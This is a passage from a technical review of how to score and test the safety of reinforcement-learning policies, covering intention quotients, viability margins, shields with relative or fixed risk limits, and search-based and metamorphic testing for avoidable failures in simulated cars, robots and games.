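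The average is misleading because it restarts the comparison at each state and ignores any safety the policy has already lost. That is right for a controller deciding what to do next, since it can't undo its earlier choices, but a score for the whole run has to count the loss against the decision that caused it. Dividing incurred risk by the number of decisions would bring the problem back, so it is better to report it per run, or per kilometre if the trips differ in length. The record also has to start early enough to include the decision that lost the safety. If it starts with the robot already on the bridge, V_min(s₀) is 0.5 and the incurred risk is zero.

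### Between the safest and the most dangerous policy

A gap of 0.1 may be nearly the worst possible result in one situation and a small part of the range in another. A normalised gap allows for this by placing the policy on a scale from 0, the safest allowed policy, to 1, the most dangerous. With V_max(s) for the highest failure probability that any allowed policy can reach from s, it is

ρ(s) = [F(s) − V_min(s)] / [V_max(s) − V_min(s)].

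Cano Córdoba and colleagues call ρ the intention quotient. The denominator, V_max(s) − V_min(s), is the scope of agency, which measures how much the choice of policy matters from state s. The ice robot that crosses every patch has a quotient of 1, because no policy can do worse.

Normalising removes information about the size of the harm. A policy that raises the chance of a collision from 0.001 to 0.002 gets a quotient of 1 if 0.002 is the worst possible, while one that raises it from 0 to 0.5 gets 0.5 if the worst possible is 1. The quotient also depends on which bad policies the evaluator allows. Suppose a car has a collision probability of 0.05 and the safest policy has 0.01. If the most dangerous policy allowed is an impatient driver at 0.06, the quotient is 0.8. If the evaluator also allows policies that chase pedestrians, and the worst of them reaches 0.9, the quotient drops to 0.045,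 although the car's safety gap is still 0.04. A safety evaluator should therefore report the scope along with the quotient, so that readers can multiply the two to recover the gap.

To score a whole run, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the scope over the states visited and average the quotient over the same states, weighted by scope. States where the policy had little influence therefore get little weight. But a quotient times its scope is the gap at that state, so the weighted average equals the sum of the gaps divided by the sum of the scopes, and it has the same averaging error. Suppose the most dangerous policy could make the delivery robot fail with certainty from any state. The scope is 1 at the choice of the bridge and 0.5 at each of the nine states after it, so the quotient for the run is 0.5 / 5.5 = 0.09. By their thresholds, a score this low is evidence that the robot was not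 trying to fail, regardless of why it chose the bridge.

#### The traffic case

Those thresholds come from the earlier example of the simulated car that hit a pedestrian. A quotient of at least 0.75 counts as evidence of intent and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, but only if the average scope is at least 0.5. On the actual run the quotient was 0.73, but the scope of 0.18 was too small for a verdict, and the average safety gap was only about 0.13. The method then adds altered versions of the run that keep the same movements and end in the same collision, five at a time, until it reaches a verdict or a limit. With 20 of them, the average quotient rose to 0.84 and the average scope just reached 0.5.

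The researchers compared this car with two others in the same situation. Cano Córdoba explains in the later thesis how they designed each one.

| Car | Runs analysed | Quotient | Scope | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intent |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | None |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intent |

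The three cars were hard to tell apart on the original run alone. The altered versions separated them clearly, and the order matches the design.

#### Does a high quotient show intent?

The argument for this reading is that a policy is unlikely to stay close to the highest possible collision probability under many different conditions by accident. A driver who merely ignores pedestrians will miss chances to hit them. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only to find evidence of intentional behaviour, since their method can't show what the system believes.

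Beliefs matter, though, as an example in the thesis shows. A car that misreads speed limit signs of 30 as 80 will speed up in every 30 zone, and its quotient for speeding there will be high. Inspecting the car's internals would reveal that it was trying to obey the limit. Cano Córdoba replies that the fault is systematic and, for everyone else on the road, "functionally equivalent" to deliberate speeding. This reply gives a good reason to take the car off the road, but it gives up part of the method's purpose, which was to distinguish intentional harm from negligent design and from accident.

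Innocent goals can also produce a high quotient if they require the same actions as the harm. If the fastest way through a crossing is also the most dangerous, a car built only for speed will look like one built to hit people. Deliberate harm can score below 1 because an agent may fall short of its goal, for which the thesis gives three possible reasons: incomplete training, competing goals, and an inaccurate model of the world. Negligence is supposed to produce a middling quotient, as it did for the car that ignored the pedestrian, but the same behavior can score low if the evaluator includes a worse policy in the comparison.

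The experiment does little to show whether the quotient measures intent. The three cars were exaggerated examples of malicious, reckless and careful driving, and the thesis describes the thresholds as reasonable but arbitrary. It adds that a fuller test would compare the scores with people's judgments of what the cars intended, which nobody had done. So the quotient measures how closely a policy's behaviour resembles that of a policy aiming at the harm. Calling that resemblance intent requires other evidence, such as what the developers trained the system to do.

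Cano Córdoba also defines a stricter test, called commitment, which requires the quotient to stay above a chosen level from some point in the run onwards, at every state where the outcome is still open. This avoids the averaging error, because a long stretch of harmless states can't dilute a high quotient. The test would still clear the delivery robot, which made one terrible choice and then made the best choices still available. That may be the right answer when judging intent, but it is the wrong one for safety, since half the deliveries end in a collapse.

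The quotient is easier to defend as a safety score, because that reading needs no assumptions about the policy's intent. Cano Córdoba proves that scoring a policy on avoiding the collision, instead of causing it, gives exactly 1 − ρ. The cautious car's 0.14 therefore means it was 86% of the way from the most dangerous policy to the safest.

### Margins when nothing goes wrong

Every score so far is zero for a policy that never leaves the viability kernel. A car that always stops one metre from the wall gets the same result as one that always stops fifty metres away. But if the model leaves out a worn brake pad or a wet road, either would probably make the first car hit the wall and not the second.

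*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) proposes counting the viable actions in each state, which are those that keep the system inside the kernel. For continuous actions, such as the force on a brake pedal, it uses the size of the viable range instead. An action's score is the count or size in the state it leads to. The paper's example is a spaceship hovering above a planet whose gravity grows stronger near the ground. At the lowest height from which the ship can still avoid crashing, only one thruster setting keeps it up, and it can never climb back. The ship is still safe there, but any other setting would lead to a crash.

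The measure also separates actions in the earlier car-and-wall example. At 8 cells from the wall and speed 3, braking and holding speed both have a Q_min of 0 when the brakes are reliable. But braking leads to a state with three viable actions, while holding speed leads to one where only full braking is viable. Holding speed is also riskier when the brakes sometimes fail, so counting viable actions ranks the two correctly without using probabilities.

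Heim and colleagues also learn the measure without a model of the system. After each step, their algorithm scores the action 0 if the system failed, and otherwise by the estimated measure of the state it reached. On a continuous version of the spaceship, the estimate was close to the correct answer after 250 samples, 8% of which were failures. On a simple model of a running robot, the algorithm found most of the viable actions after 500 samples, again with 8% failures. Both systems had one state variable and one action variable, so the researchers could compute the correct answer by brute force. They name higher dimensions as a key challenge.

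A count of actions has limits as a score because splitting "brake" into ten braking strengths raises the count without making the car safer. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues point to a subtler problem with summing the count, or its logarithm, over a run. A state gets credit for every viable action, including those that lead to states with very few viable actions. A policy can then score well by passing through states that have many viable actions, even if the extra ones lead to states with very few.

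They use the policy's entropy instead, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. A policy that picks evenly among three actions has an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.1, and one that always picks the same action has an entropy of 0. A policy that never leaves the kernel can choose only viable actions, so to keep its total entropy high it has to stay where many actions are viable. This total is discounted, so later steps count less. Training multiplies the total by a setting called the temperature, adds the result to the ordinary reward, and subtracts a penalty for failure.

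In a grid world with a cliff, higher temperatures moved the policy's path further from the edge. Massiani and colleagues then trained policies for two simulated robots without disturbances and tested them with random noise added to every action. The pendulum had to lean towards an angle its motor was too weak to hold, and the hopper had to hop forward on one leg. Pendulum actions range from −2 to 2 and hopper actions from −1 to 1. The table shows the share of test runs without a failure.

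| Temperature | Pendulum, no noise | Pendulum, noise up to 1.6 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Without noise, all four pendulum policies have a failure rate and a safety gap of zero. With strong noise, one always fails and another never does.

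The extra margin reduced performance. The pendulum stayed closer to upright and the hopper moved more slowly. In some training runs at high temperatures, the hopper learned to stand still. High temperatures can also reduce safety. If the penalty for failure stays fixed, then at a high enough temperature the reward for varied actions will outweigh the penalty for some failures.

These results are good evidence for the training method but weaker evidence for entropy as a score. The researchers tested the version of each policy that always takes its most likely action. Such a policy has little or no entropy, however wide its margins, so the score can't rank the policies that engineers would deploy. The score is also meaningless for a policy that sometimes fails, because entropy rises with dangerous options as well as safe ones.

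An evaluator who can describe the likely disturbances is probably better off adding them to the model. V_min then rises above zero in many states inside the old kernel, and the evaluator can use incurred risk to distinguish narrow margins from wide ones in units of probability, as with the car with unreliable brakes. The result depends on how much noise the evaluator adds, so trying several levels is worthwhile. At noise of up to 0.5, the hopper trained at temperature 0.9 did better than the one trained at 1.0 (0.95 against 0.83). At noise of up to 1.0 it did worse (0.34 against 0.48), though results varied so much between training runs that this reversal could be chance.

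## Setting the limit: relative or absolute thresholds

Someone must decide how much risk is too much before a score can be used to judge whether a policy is acceptable. Most research on such limits concerns shields, which apply a limit to each action while the system is running. An evaluator can apply the same limits to recorded decisions or to a whole policy, and faces the same difficulties.

### The classical shield

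The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues introduced allows an action only if the system can still guarantee safety after every possible outcome. If the earlier car, 8 cells from a wall at speed 3, has reliable brakes, it may brake or hold its speed but not accelerate.

When the brakes sometimes fail, no action can guarantee safety, so this rule allows none. Heck and colleagues extend the classical shield to such cases by allowing only the actions with the lowest Q_min, which is the strictest possible limit. The car must then brake, at a risk of 0.013, rather than hold its speed, at a risk of 0.118. The robot on the ice must walk round both patches it can avoid.

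### Limits relative to the safest action

Jansen and colleagues loosened the rule. Their shield allows action a in state s if

δ · Q_min(s,a) ≤ V_min(s),

where δ is a number from 0 to 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and at δ = 0 everything does. At δ = 0.5 an action may carry up to twice the lowest achievable risk. Crossing an avoidable patch of ice has a Q_min of 0.19 where V_min is 0.1, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows it.

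The argument for a relative limit is that in some states every action is dangerous, and the shield should still steer the system towards the least dangerous one. The safest action always passes a relative limit, so the system always has at least one allowed action.

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on PAC-MAN, in which ghosts chase a player who is collecting dots in a maze. A game ends when the player has collected every dot, which earns 500 points, or when a ghost catches the player, which loses 500. Each dot earns 10 points and each step loses 1. The table shows averages over 300 training games.

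| Maze | Ghosts | Win rate, no shield | Win rate, shield | Score, no shield | Score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.84 | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.40 | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.07 | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −129 | 340 |

With one ghost, the shield made a huge difference. With four, the ghosts won almost every game with or without it, because a shield that looks ten steps ahead can't stop them from slowly surrounding the player. The shield still raised the score by about 470 points, because the player lasted longer and collected more dots before losing. Whether an evaluator sees a great improvement or none therefore depends on whether they look only at the score or only at the final outcome.

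In a second test, a forklift had to deliver packages in a warehouse without hitting other vehicles. The researchers shielded only the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. The share of runs in which the forklift delivered every package rose from 0.16 with no shield to 0.31 with two crossings shielded and 0.71 with eight. Shielding more than eight had little further effect.

These tests show that a relative shield can help a learning agent, but they are a poor guide to how strict the limit should be. The method lowers δ whenever the agent stops making progress and restores it afterwards, and the researchers did not compare different starting values.

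### Fixed limits and the fallback

A fixed limit θ allows an action if Q_min(s,a) ≤ θ, whatever the state. It is easy to explain and to write into a requirement, but in some states it may allow no action at all. For the car with unreliable brakes, a limit of 0.05 allows only braking. A limit of 0.01 forbids braking too, although the car has no safer choice.

When no action meets the limit, the usual remedy is to fall back on the safest one, as Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) do in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. An evaluator needs the same exception, because counting every recorded action above the limit as a breach would fault a driver for braking as hard as possible, even when nothing safer was possible.

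With this fallback, a fixed limit is strictest in the most dangerous states, because only the safest action is allowed once V_min exceeds θ. Brorholt and colleagues use a softer fallback, in which the shield allows every action within a margin κ of the safest one if no action meets the fixed limit. This can allow more risk in a state just over the limit than in one just under it. If θ and κ are both 0.05, for example, the shield allows risks up to 0.05 in a state with a V_min of 0.049, but up to 0.101 in a state with a V_min of 0.051. Setting κ well below θ makes this jump smaller.

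Könighofer and colleagues compared a strict and a permissive fixed limit in a two-player version of the game Snake. Each snake tries to be the first to eat all the apples of its own colour, and collisions can end the game. While the snake moved along a corridor, the shield computed the risk of each possible turn at the next crossing. Training scores were slightly lower with a limit of 0.01 than with a limit of 0.5. The strict shield kept the snake away from apples that carried even a small risk, which gave the opponent time to finish first.

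### Ratios and margins

A relative threshold can be defined in several ways, and the choice matters most where the safest action carries little or no risk. Jansen and colleagues' rule compares probabilities of failure. If V_min is 0, any multiple of it is also 0, so for any δ above 0 the rule permits no risk. If a car could certainly avoid a crash by stopping, the rule forbids any action with even a one-in-a-million chance of collision.

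Cano Córdoba compares probabilities of staying safe instead. The thesis's shield allows an action if

1 − Q_min(s,a) ≥ λ · (1 − V_min(s)).

If λ = 0.6 and the safest action avoids harm with probability 0.75, the shield allows any action that can still avoid harm with probability at least 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. A fixed limit of 0.6 would require that probability to be at least 0.6. Where the safest action carries no risk, the relative limit allows actions with up to a 40% chance of harm.

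The two ratios give very different limits. If the factor is one half and the safest policy fails 10% of the time, the ratio of failure probabilities allows a risk of up to 20%, while the ratio of safety probabilities allows up to 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 55%. Cano Córdoba illustrates the rule with these numbers but accepts any action that can still avoid harm with probability 20%, which fits neither ratio.

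An additive limit avoids ratios altogether. It allows an action if

Q_min(s,a) ≤ V_min(s) + κ,

so each decision may add at most κ to the lowest achievable risk. The next table gives the highest Q_min that each rule allows in four states.

| Rule | V_min = 0 | V_min = 0.01 | V_min = 0.25 | V_min = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of failure probabilities, δ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Ratio of safety probabilities, λ = 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.406 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
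| Additive margin, κ = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Fixed limit, θ = 0.05, with fallback | 0.05 | 0.05 | safest action only | safest action only |

The rule in the first row forbids all risk where the system could be perfectly safe, and once V_min reaches 0.5 it allows anything, including certain failure. Jansen and colleagues point out that the shield can switch to δ = 1 in critical situations, which would solve the second problem but not the first.

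The ratio of safety probabilities is more reasonable than it looks in the second row, because λ = 0.6 is a very loose setting. Rearranging the formula gives a maximum excess risk of (1 − λ)(1 − V_min). With λ = 0.99, this maximum is 0.01 when V_min is 0, and it shrinks as V_min rises.

### How small excesses accumulate

All of these rules check one decision at a time and assume that every later decision will be as safe as possible. A policy can therefore pass every check and still fail most of the time. For example, the robot might face a longer path with 20 patches of ice, of which it can avoid all but the last. V_min is 0.1 throughout, and crossing any avoidable patch has a Q_min of 0.19. A shield allows every crossing if it uses δ = 0.5, a fixed limit of 0.2, or an additive margin of 0.09. A robot that crosses all 20 patches falls with probability 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88.

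The total can amount to certain failure. In an example from Cano Córdoba, one action usually returns the system to the same state but sometimes fails, while another ends the run, nearly always safely. Let the first fail with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.01. A system that takes the first action once and then the second stays safe with probability 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, which is exactly 0.9 times the best achievable 0.99. A shield with λ = 0.9 therefore allows the first action every time, and a policy that always chooses it is certain to fail eventually.

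The risks incurred at each decision add up to the safety gap, so an additive margin of κ per decision keeps the gap to at most κT over T decisions. This guarantee is often weak. If the safest policy never fails, a policy that adds a risk of 0.01 at each of 100 decisions fails in 63% of runs.

One could instead assume that every later decision will be as dangerous as possible, and allow an action only if the risk is still below a fixed limit. This bounds the total risk, but Jansen and colleagues, who mention the option, warn that it may be too restrictive or leave no allowed action. On the path with 20 patches and a limit of 0.2, it would block the robot at the start, because even if the robot walked round the first patch, it could still cross the other 19, with an 86% chance of falling.

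### Why no shield can do everything

An operator usually wants a limit on the whole run, for example that the system fails in at most 1% of trips. An ideal shield would keep every policy within the limit and never interfere with a policy that already meets it. The classical shield does both when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a system for which no shield does both.

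The proof uses a small example in which a robot enters a left or a right corridor with equal probability. In each corridor it can take a safe action, which never fails, or a risky one, which always fails. The limit is a failure probability of 0.5. A policy that takes the risky action only in the left corridor fails half the time and meets the limit, as does one that takes it only in the right corridor. A policy that takes it in both corridors always fails, so it exceeds the limit.

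Suppose the robot is in the left corridor and proposes the risky action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the policy that takes risks only on the left, even though that policy is within the limit. If the shield allows the action, it has to block the risky action on the right to keep the total within 0.5, which interferes with the policy that takes risks only on the right. The correct decision depends on what the robot would have done in the other corridor, which the shield cannot observe.

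An evaluator who has only the log of a single run has the same problem, and can't tell whether the policy meets a limit on the total failure probability. With a model and access to the policy's choice in every state, the evaluator can compute that probability. The theorem restricts what a shield can do during a run and doesn't apply to this calculation.

#### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield observes only one path, so it needs an assumption about the others. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues uses the assumption that the policy would have made the safest choices everywhere else. Its budget is the limit minus V_min at the start. It adds up the risk incurred along the path, weighting each decision by the probability of reaching it. It allows the policy's choices until the next one would push the total over the budget, and then allows only the safest actions.

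For the robot with three patches of ice and a limit of 0.2, the budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Crossing the first patch uses 0.09 of it. Crossing the second would use another 0.081, so the shield makes the robot walk round it. The robot then falls with probability 0.19, within the limit.

This works because there is only one path to follow. The corridor example has two corridors, and the robot reaches each with probability 0.5. Taking the risky action in either corridor therefore uses exactly the budget of 0.5, so the shield allows it in both, and the robot always fails. The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but it can allow a policy that exceeds it.

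The pessimistic shield makes the opposite assumption, that the policy would have made the most dangerous choices everywhere else. It allows a risky choice only once the policy has taken so little risk on the current path that the total would stay within the limit even under that assumption. It therefore blocks the risky action in both corridors. This guarantees that the limit is met, but it also blocks actions by policies that would have met the limit without the shield.

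The two shields can disagree about the same decision. If the ice robot tosses a coin to decide whether to cross the first patch, the incurred risk is 0.045, which is within the optimistic shield's budget of 0.1. The pessimistic shield requires an incurred safety of at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071, where 0.271 is the risk of the most dangerous policy. The coin toss has an incurred safety of only 0.0405, so the pessimistic shield blocks it.

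#### Saturated shields

A saturated shield keeps every policy within the limit, and allowing any further policy would break that guarantee. In the corridor example, one saturated shield allows the risky action only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. A third allows it with a probability of up to one half on each side. All three use the full limit of 0.5 but divide it differently.

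Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist but have no general algorithm for finding one, so they approach one step by step. Their offline method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the policy's past choices. It adds each choice to the allowed set if the most dangerous policy that the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The order matters because a useless risk early in the log can use up the allowance needed for a valuable one later.

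An online version needs no log. It blocks a new risky choice the first time the policy proposes it and, if the limit permits, allows it from the next run on. The shield has to wait for the next run because, if it updated itself during a run, it would approve the risky action in whichever corridor the robot entered, and the robot would always fail.

Both versions depend on the run's history so far. A memoryless version depends only on the current state, so it is more compact and can generalise from fewer examples.

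### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four systems, the largest with about 87,000 states. One was a small grid with slippery cells and a pit, two were drone deliveries among obstacles and other drones, and the fourth was a power manager that had to serve as many requests as possible before its battery ran out. For each system they used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random. They applied limits of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 to the slippery grid and 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 to the others, giving 36 combinations of system, agent and limit.

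The greedy power manager with a limit of 0.01 shows the differences most clearly.

| Shield | Failure probability | Share of the agent's choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.479 | all |
| Classical | 0.000 | 0.771 |
| Relative, ratio of failure probabilities | 0.000 | 0.771 |
| Relative, additive | 0.479 | all |
| Optimistic | 0.165 | all |
| Pessimistic | 0.000 | 0.767 |
| Online | 0.010 | 0.790 |
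| Offline | 0.010 | 0.792 |
| Memoryless | 0.009 | 0.794 |

The additive shield blocked nothing, and the agent failed as often as it did without a shield. Small excesses probably accumulated, since a total excess of 0.479 spread evenly over a 50-step episode is just under 0.01 per decision. The optimistic shield reduced failures but still missed the limit by a wide margin. The online, offline and memoryless shields all met the limit and blocked slightly fewer choices than the classical shield.

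Across all 36 combinations, the additive shield exceeded the limit 12 times and the optimistic shield about half the time. The additive shield often blocked either almost everything that the classical shield blocked or almost nothing, depending on whether typical risks fell just above or just below the margin. For the greedy agent in the smaller drone task, the additive shield's failure probability was 0.001 at limits of 0.01 and 0.05, then jumped to 0.240 at a limit of 0.2, the same as with no shield. The offline shield's failure probability rose more gradually, from 0.010 to 0.050 to 0.200 at the same limits.

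The optimistic shield probably performs poorly because the weighting makes later risks in a large system count for almost nothing, so the shield seldom uses up its budget. The random agent in the larger drone task failed with probability 0.78 under a limit of 0.2.

In the larger drone task with a limit of 0.2, the additive shield was both safer and less intrusive than the offline shield, which guaranteed the limit. The greedy agent failed with probability 0.139 and kept 92% of its choices under the additive shield, compared with 0.200 and 74% under the offline shield. But the additive shield came with no guarantee, so an engineer would have had to compute the total failure probability to find out that it was safer.

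Looking at past decisions helped in some systems but not others. On the slippery grid with a limit of 0.1, the offline shield allowed 20% of the greedy agent's choices, while the memoryless shield allowed 2%. For the power manager, the memoryless shield did slightly better. The extra computation was manageable, and the slowest shield checked about 700 actions a second. In most cases, about 40,000 recorded steps were enough for the offline shield to allow nearly as many choices as it ever would.

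These tests provide incomplete evidence about relative limits because they did not start from states where some risk is unavoidable, which is where such limits are most useful. In every system the agent could avoid failure with certainty from the start, so V_min there was 0 and the shield based on the ratio of failure probabilities behaved exactly like the classical one, whatever the value of δ. All the shields also relied on a complete and correct model, a condition that shields built on learned models can't meet.

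### Choosing a limit

If the purpose is to cap harm to the public, the limit should be absolute and apply to the failure probability of the whole run. An evaluator with a model or a simulator can check that probability directly, without setting a limit on individual decisions. If V_min at the start exceeds the limit, no policy can pass, and the fix has to come from outside the policy, such as better brakes or a ban on driving on ice.

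A relative limit is better for judging whether the policy chose well. The additive form is usually the most suitable, because it has the same units as incurred risk and still works where V_min is 0. It should normally apply to the total over a run, because a limit on each decision can fail a policy whose total is acceptable. For example, dividing a total limit of 0.01 evenly over 50 decisions allows 0.0002 per decision, which would fail a policy that added 0.005 in one decision and nothing in the others. A per-decision margin works better for choosing which decisions to inspect. It should be larger than the error in the Q_min estimates, or many of the flagged decisions will be noise.

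The ratio of failure probabilities suits systems in which some risk is always present and well measured. For a surgical robot whose safest policy still fails in 2% of operations, "no more than twice the unavoidable risk" is a clear requirement. When V_min is near zero, however, small errors in estimating it can change whether a policy meets the limit. If the true minimum is 0.0002 but the estimate is 0.0001, a policy with a failure probability of 0.0003 will be judged to exceed the limit even though it meets it.

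For control during operation, a fixed or additive limit with a fallback to the safest action takes little computation and always leaves the system an action it can take. Someone still has to compute or measure how often the shielded system fails over whole runs. The share of decisions that pass can't replace that failure rate, since the greedy power manager passed every additive check but failed nearly half the time.

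The evaluation should also test the system as it will operate. In the Snake tests, Könighofer and colleagues trained one agent without a shield and another with a shield set to a fixed limit of 0.01. When tested without a shield, the first agent won 870 of 1,000 games and the second won 698. With the shield, they won 913 and 906. The second agent had never experienced the consequences of the blocked actions, so it had not learned to avoid them. Penalising it for each blocked action during training raised its wins without the shield only to 776. A good result under a shield is therefore weak evidence about the policy itself, and if operators might switch the shield off, the evaluator has to test the policy without it as well.

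## Testing the policy and tracing avoidable failures to decisions

An evaluator with an exact model of a small system can compute a policy's scores directly. Many learned policies work in systems too large for that, so the evaluator has to run them instead. But a policy good enough to consider deploying rarely fails in ordinary runs, so the evaluator has to search for failures, work out which ones another policy could have avoided, and then find the decisions that caused them.

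### Finding runs that fail

Jain and colleagues search for failing runs by letting the policy make every decision while a program picks the outcomes. When an action has several possible outcomes, the program picks the one that looks closest to failure. It calculates closeness from the definition of failure. For example, if a truck fails by driving past position 30, a truck at position 24 is 6 away. When several outcomes tie, the program looks further ahead until one looks closer to failure than the others or it reaches a failure state.

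In tests with 1,000 runs per setting, this search found many more failures than picking outcomes at random. Looking ahead without limit worked best but took by far the longest. The evaluator still needs ordinary runs to estimate how often the policy fails in use, because the search may pick outcomes that are very unlikely there.

Another approach is to start the policy in a dangerous state. Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022) did this in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* with agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros. Their program tries actions until it finds a route to the end of the level, and backs up whenever the character dies. The points on the route where it had to back up are boundary states. The character can still survive from there, but at least one action may lead to a dead end. Because outcomes are random, the program has to repeat each action.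 To see an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c, it needs log(1 − c)/log(1 − p) attempts, which is 22 for p = 0.1 and c = 0.9.

The tests put an agent at each boundary state and let it play for 40 steps. The safest agent, which could only run and jump to the right, failed 10% of these tests. The least safe agent, which had the most actions to choose from, failed 38%. Starting a few steps before or after the boundary exposed failures that the first tests had missed. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the agents had taken days on a cluster.

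The search had already found a way to survive from every boundary state, which is some evidence that the failures in these tests were avoidable. The evidence isn't conclusive in a random game, because the successful route may have depended on luck. We also can't infer much about ordinary play from the percentages, because a careful agent might never reach some of these positions.

In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) propose importance-driven testing, which concentrates tests on the states where the agent's decision matters most. If the evaluator has a model, one simple measure of importance is the difference between the highest and lowest Q_min among the available actions. For the delivery robot that could take a safe road or a bridge with a 0.5 chance of collapse, the difference is 0.5 at the turn-off. If all actions on the bridge are equally safe, the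 difference there is 0, so the evaluator would learn nothing about the robot's choices by testing there. The measure doesn't include how often the policy reaches a state, so an evaluator with limited time may want to multiply it by that frequency.

### Confirming that a better policy exists

Steinmetz and colleagues call a state a bug if the tested policy's failure probability F(s) is higher than V_min(s). The policy's action in a bug state may be good, because the mistake can come later. In an example from Jain and colleagues, a car accelerates towards a wall, and the state in which it turned a corner 27 steps earlier is also a bug.

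A narrower definition would count only states in which the action itself is wrong. Steinmetz and colleagues rejected it because a policy can fail without ever taking a wrong action. Suppose a robot has to leave a building and is in one of two neighbouring rooms, each with an exit. Walking into the other room does no harm, since the robot can still leave from there, but a robot that always does this never gets out.

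#### Why bounds are not enough

When V_min is too hard to compute, a tester can still confirm a bug with an upper bound on it, but not with a lower bound. For example, if the policy fails with probability 0.4 from state s, the upper bound on V_min(s) must be below 0.4 to confirm a bug.

Comparing two states seems to let us prove that s is a bug without finding a better policy. Suppose the policy fails with probability 0.1 from another state, s₀, and the bounds show that V_min differs by less than 0.3 between the two states. The policy's failure probability rises by 0.3 from s₀ to s, which is more than V_min can rise, so s must be a bug.

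However, Steinmetz and colleagues prove that such comparisons never confirm a bug that the upper bound alone would miss. In this example, the bounds rule out a difference of 0.3 only if the upper bound on V_min(s) is less than 0.3 above the lower bound on V_min(s₀). That lower bound is at most 0.1, because the tested policy itself achieves 0.1 from s₀. The upper bound on V_min(s) must therefore be below 0.4, which already confirms the bug. An upper bound this low normally comes from another policy that does better, so an evaluator with only general bounds has to produce such a policy.

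One way to check whether a failure was avoidable, using little compute, is to try every short sequence of actions and then hand control back to the tested policy. Steinmetz and colleagues did this with sequences of up to two actions for policies that solve planning puzzles, where failure meant not reaching the goal. In six of the puzzle domains, actions can be undone, so the goal was reachable from every state and every failure was known to be avoidable without a search. The short search confirmed that between 20% and 98% of these failures were avoidable, depending on the domain.

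Three other domains had dead ends, and for each the researchers wrote a program that decides exactly whether the goal is still reachable. In one domain, the goal was already unreachable from about 95% of the test states where the policy failed. The figures for the other two were 99% and 100%. The test states came from random moves, which easily lead to dead ends in these domains. Treating every failure as a bug would have been nearly always wrong in these three domains, although always correct in the other six.

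### Comparing a state with a harder version

Sometimes the tested policy itself shows that a better policy exists. Suppose a car crashes on a motorway with two other cars ahead but gets through safely when a third is added. In the first case, it could have driven as if the third car were there, so the crash was avoidable.

Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, turn this idea into a general test. It is a form of metamorphic testing, a technique from software engineering for programs whose correct output nobody knows. The tester runs the program on two related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. Here the inputs are a state s and an easier version t. "Easier" means that for every policy starting from s, there is a policy starting from t that succeeds whenever the first one does. It follows that

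V_min(t) ≤ V_min(s) ≤ F(s).

If the policy fails more often from t than from s, then F(t) > F(s) ≥ V_min(t), so t is a bug with a safety gap of at least F(t) − F(s).

The researchers tested policies for driving on a motorway, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs. For each state, the program tried up to 500 slightly harder versions, made by adding a car at a safe distance, raising the ground or roughening the terrain. The changes had to be small because a policy that fails in some state will probably also fail in a much harder one.

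On the motorway, where the exact answer was available, the method found 553 bugs on average, compared with 589 for a perfect test. A faster version runs each state only once and uses the same random numbers for the easier and harder states. It found 71 of the 80 avoidable failures on the motorway, and averaged 59 for the spacecraft and 13 for the walker. A simple test that flags the policy for changing its action when a state gets easier found only 40 of the 80. For the spacecraft, the researchers searched for alternatives from the states where the policy failed and found that at least half of these failures were unavoidable.

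Fixing the random numbers makes the comparison quick, but it means judging decisions with hindsight. A choice that fails under one sequence of random events may still be the safest on average. This rarely mattered for the spacecraft, where 98% of the failures identified this way were also bugs when the researchers compared failure probabilities.

Those probabilities were estimated from 50 runs per state, which risks false bug reports when there are up to 500 comparisons. Suppose the true failure probability is 20% in the tested state and in all the harder versions. At least one harder version will almost certainly get a lower estimate by chance, and the program will report a bug. Eniser and colleagues leave confidence bounds to later work, so for now an evaluator should repeat the comparison with fresh runs before accepting a bug.

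The method also depends on the policy doing well in some states. It finds no bugs in a policy that fails equally often in the easier and harder states, however bad that policy is.

### Tracing the failure to a decision

Once the evaluator knows that a failure was avoidable, the remaining task is to find the decision that made it possible. Jain and colleagues do this for worst-case safety by looking for faults, in three steps:

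1. Take a run that ends in a failure state.
2. Work backwards from the end, using a search such as TarjanSafe to decide whether each state is inside the kernel.
3. Report a fault wherever the state is inside the kernel and the policy's action has a possible outcome outside it.

Working backwards lets the program reuse its results for later states when it checks earlier ones. Proving a fault can still be much harder than proving a bug, which only requires finding one safe policy from the state, because the program must also show that no policy is safe from one of the outcomes.

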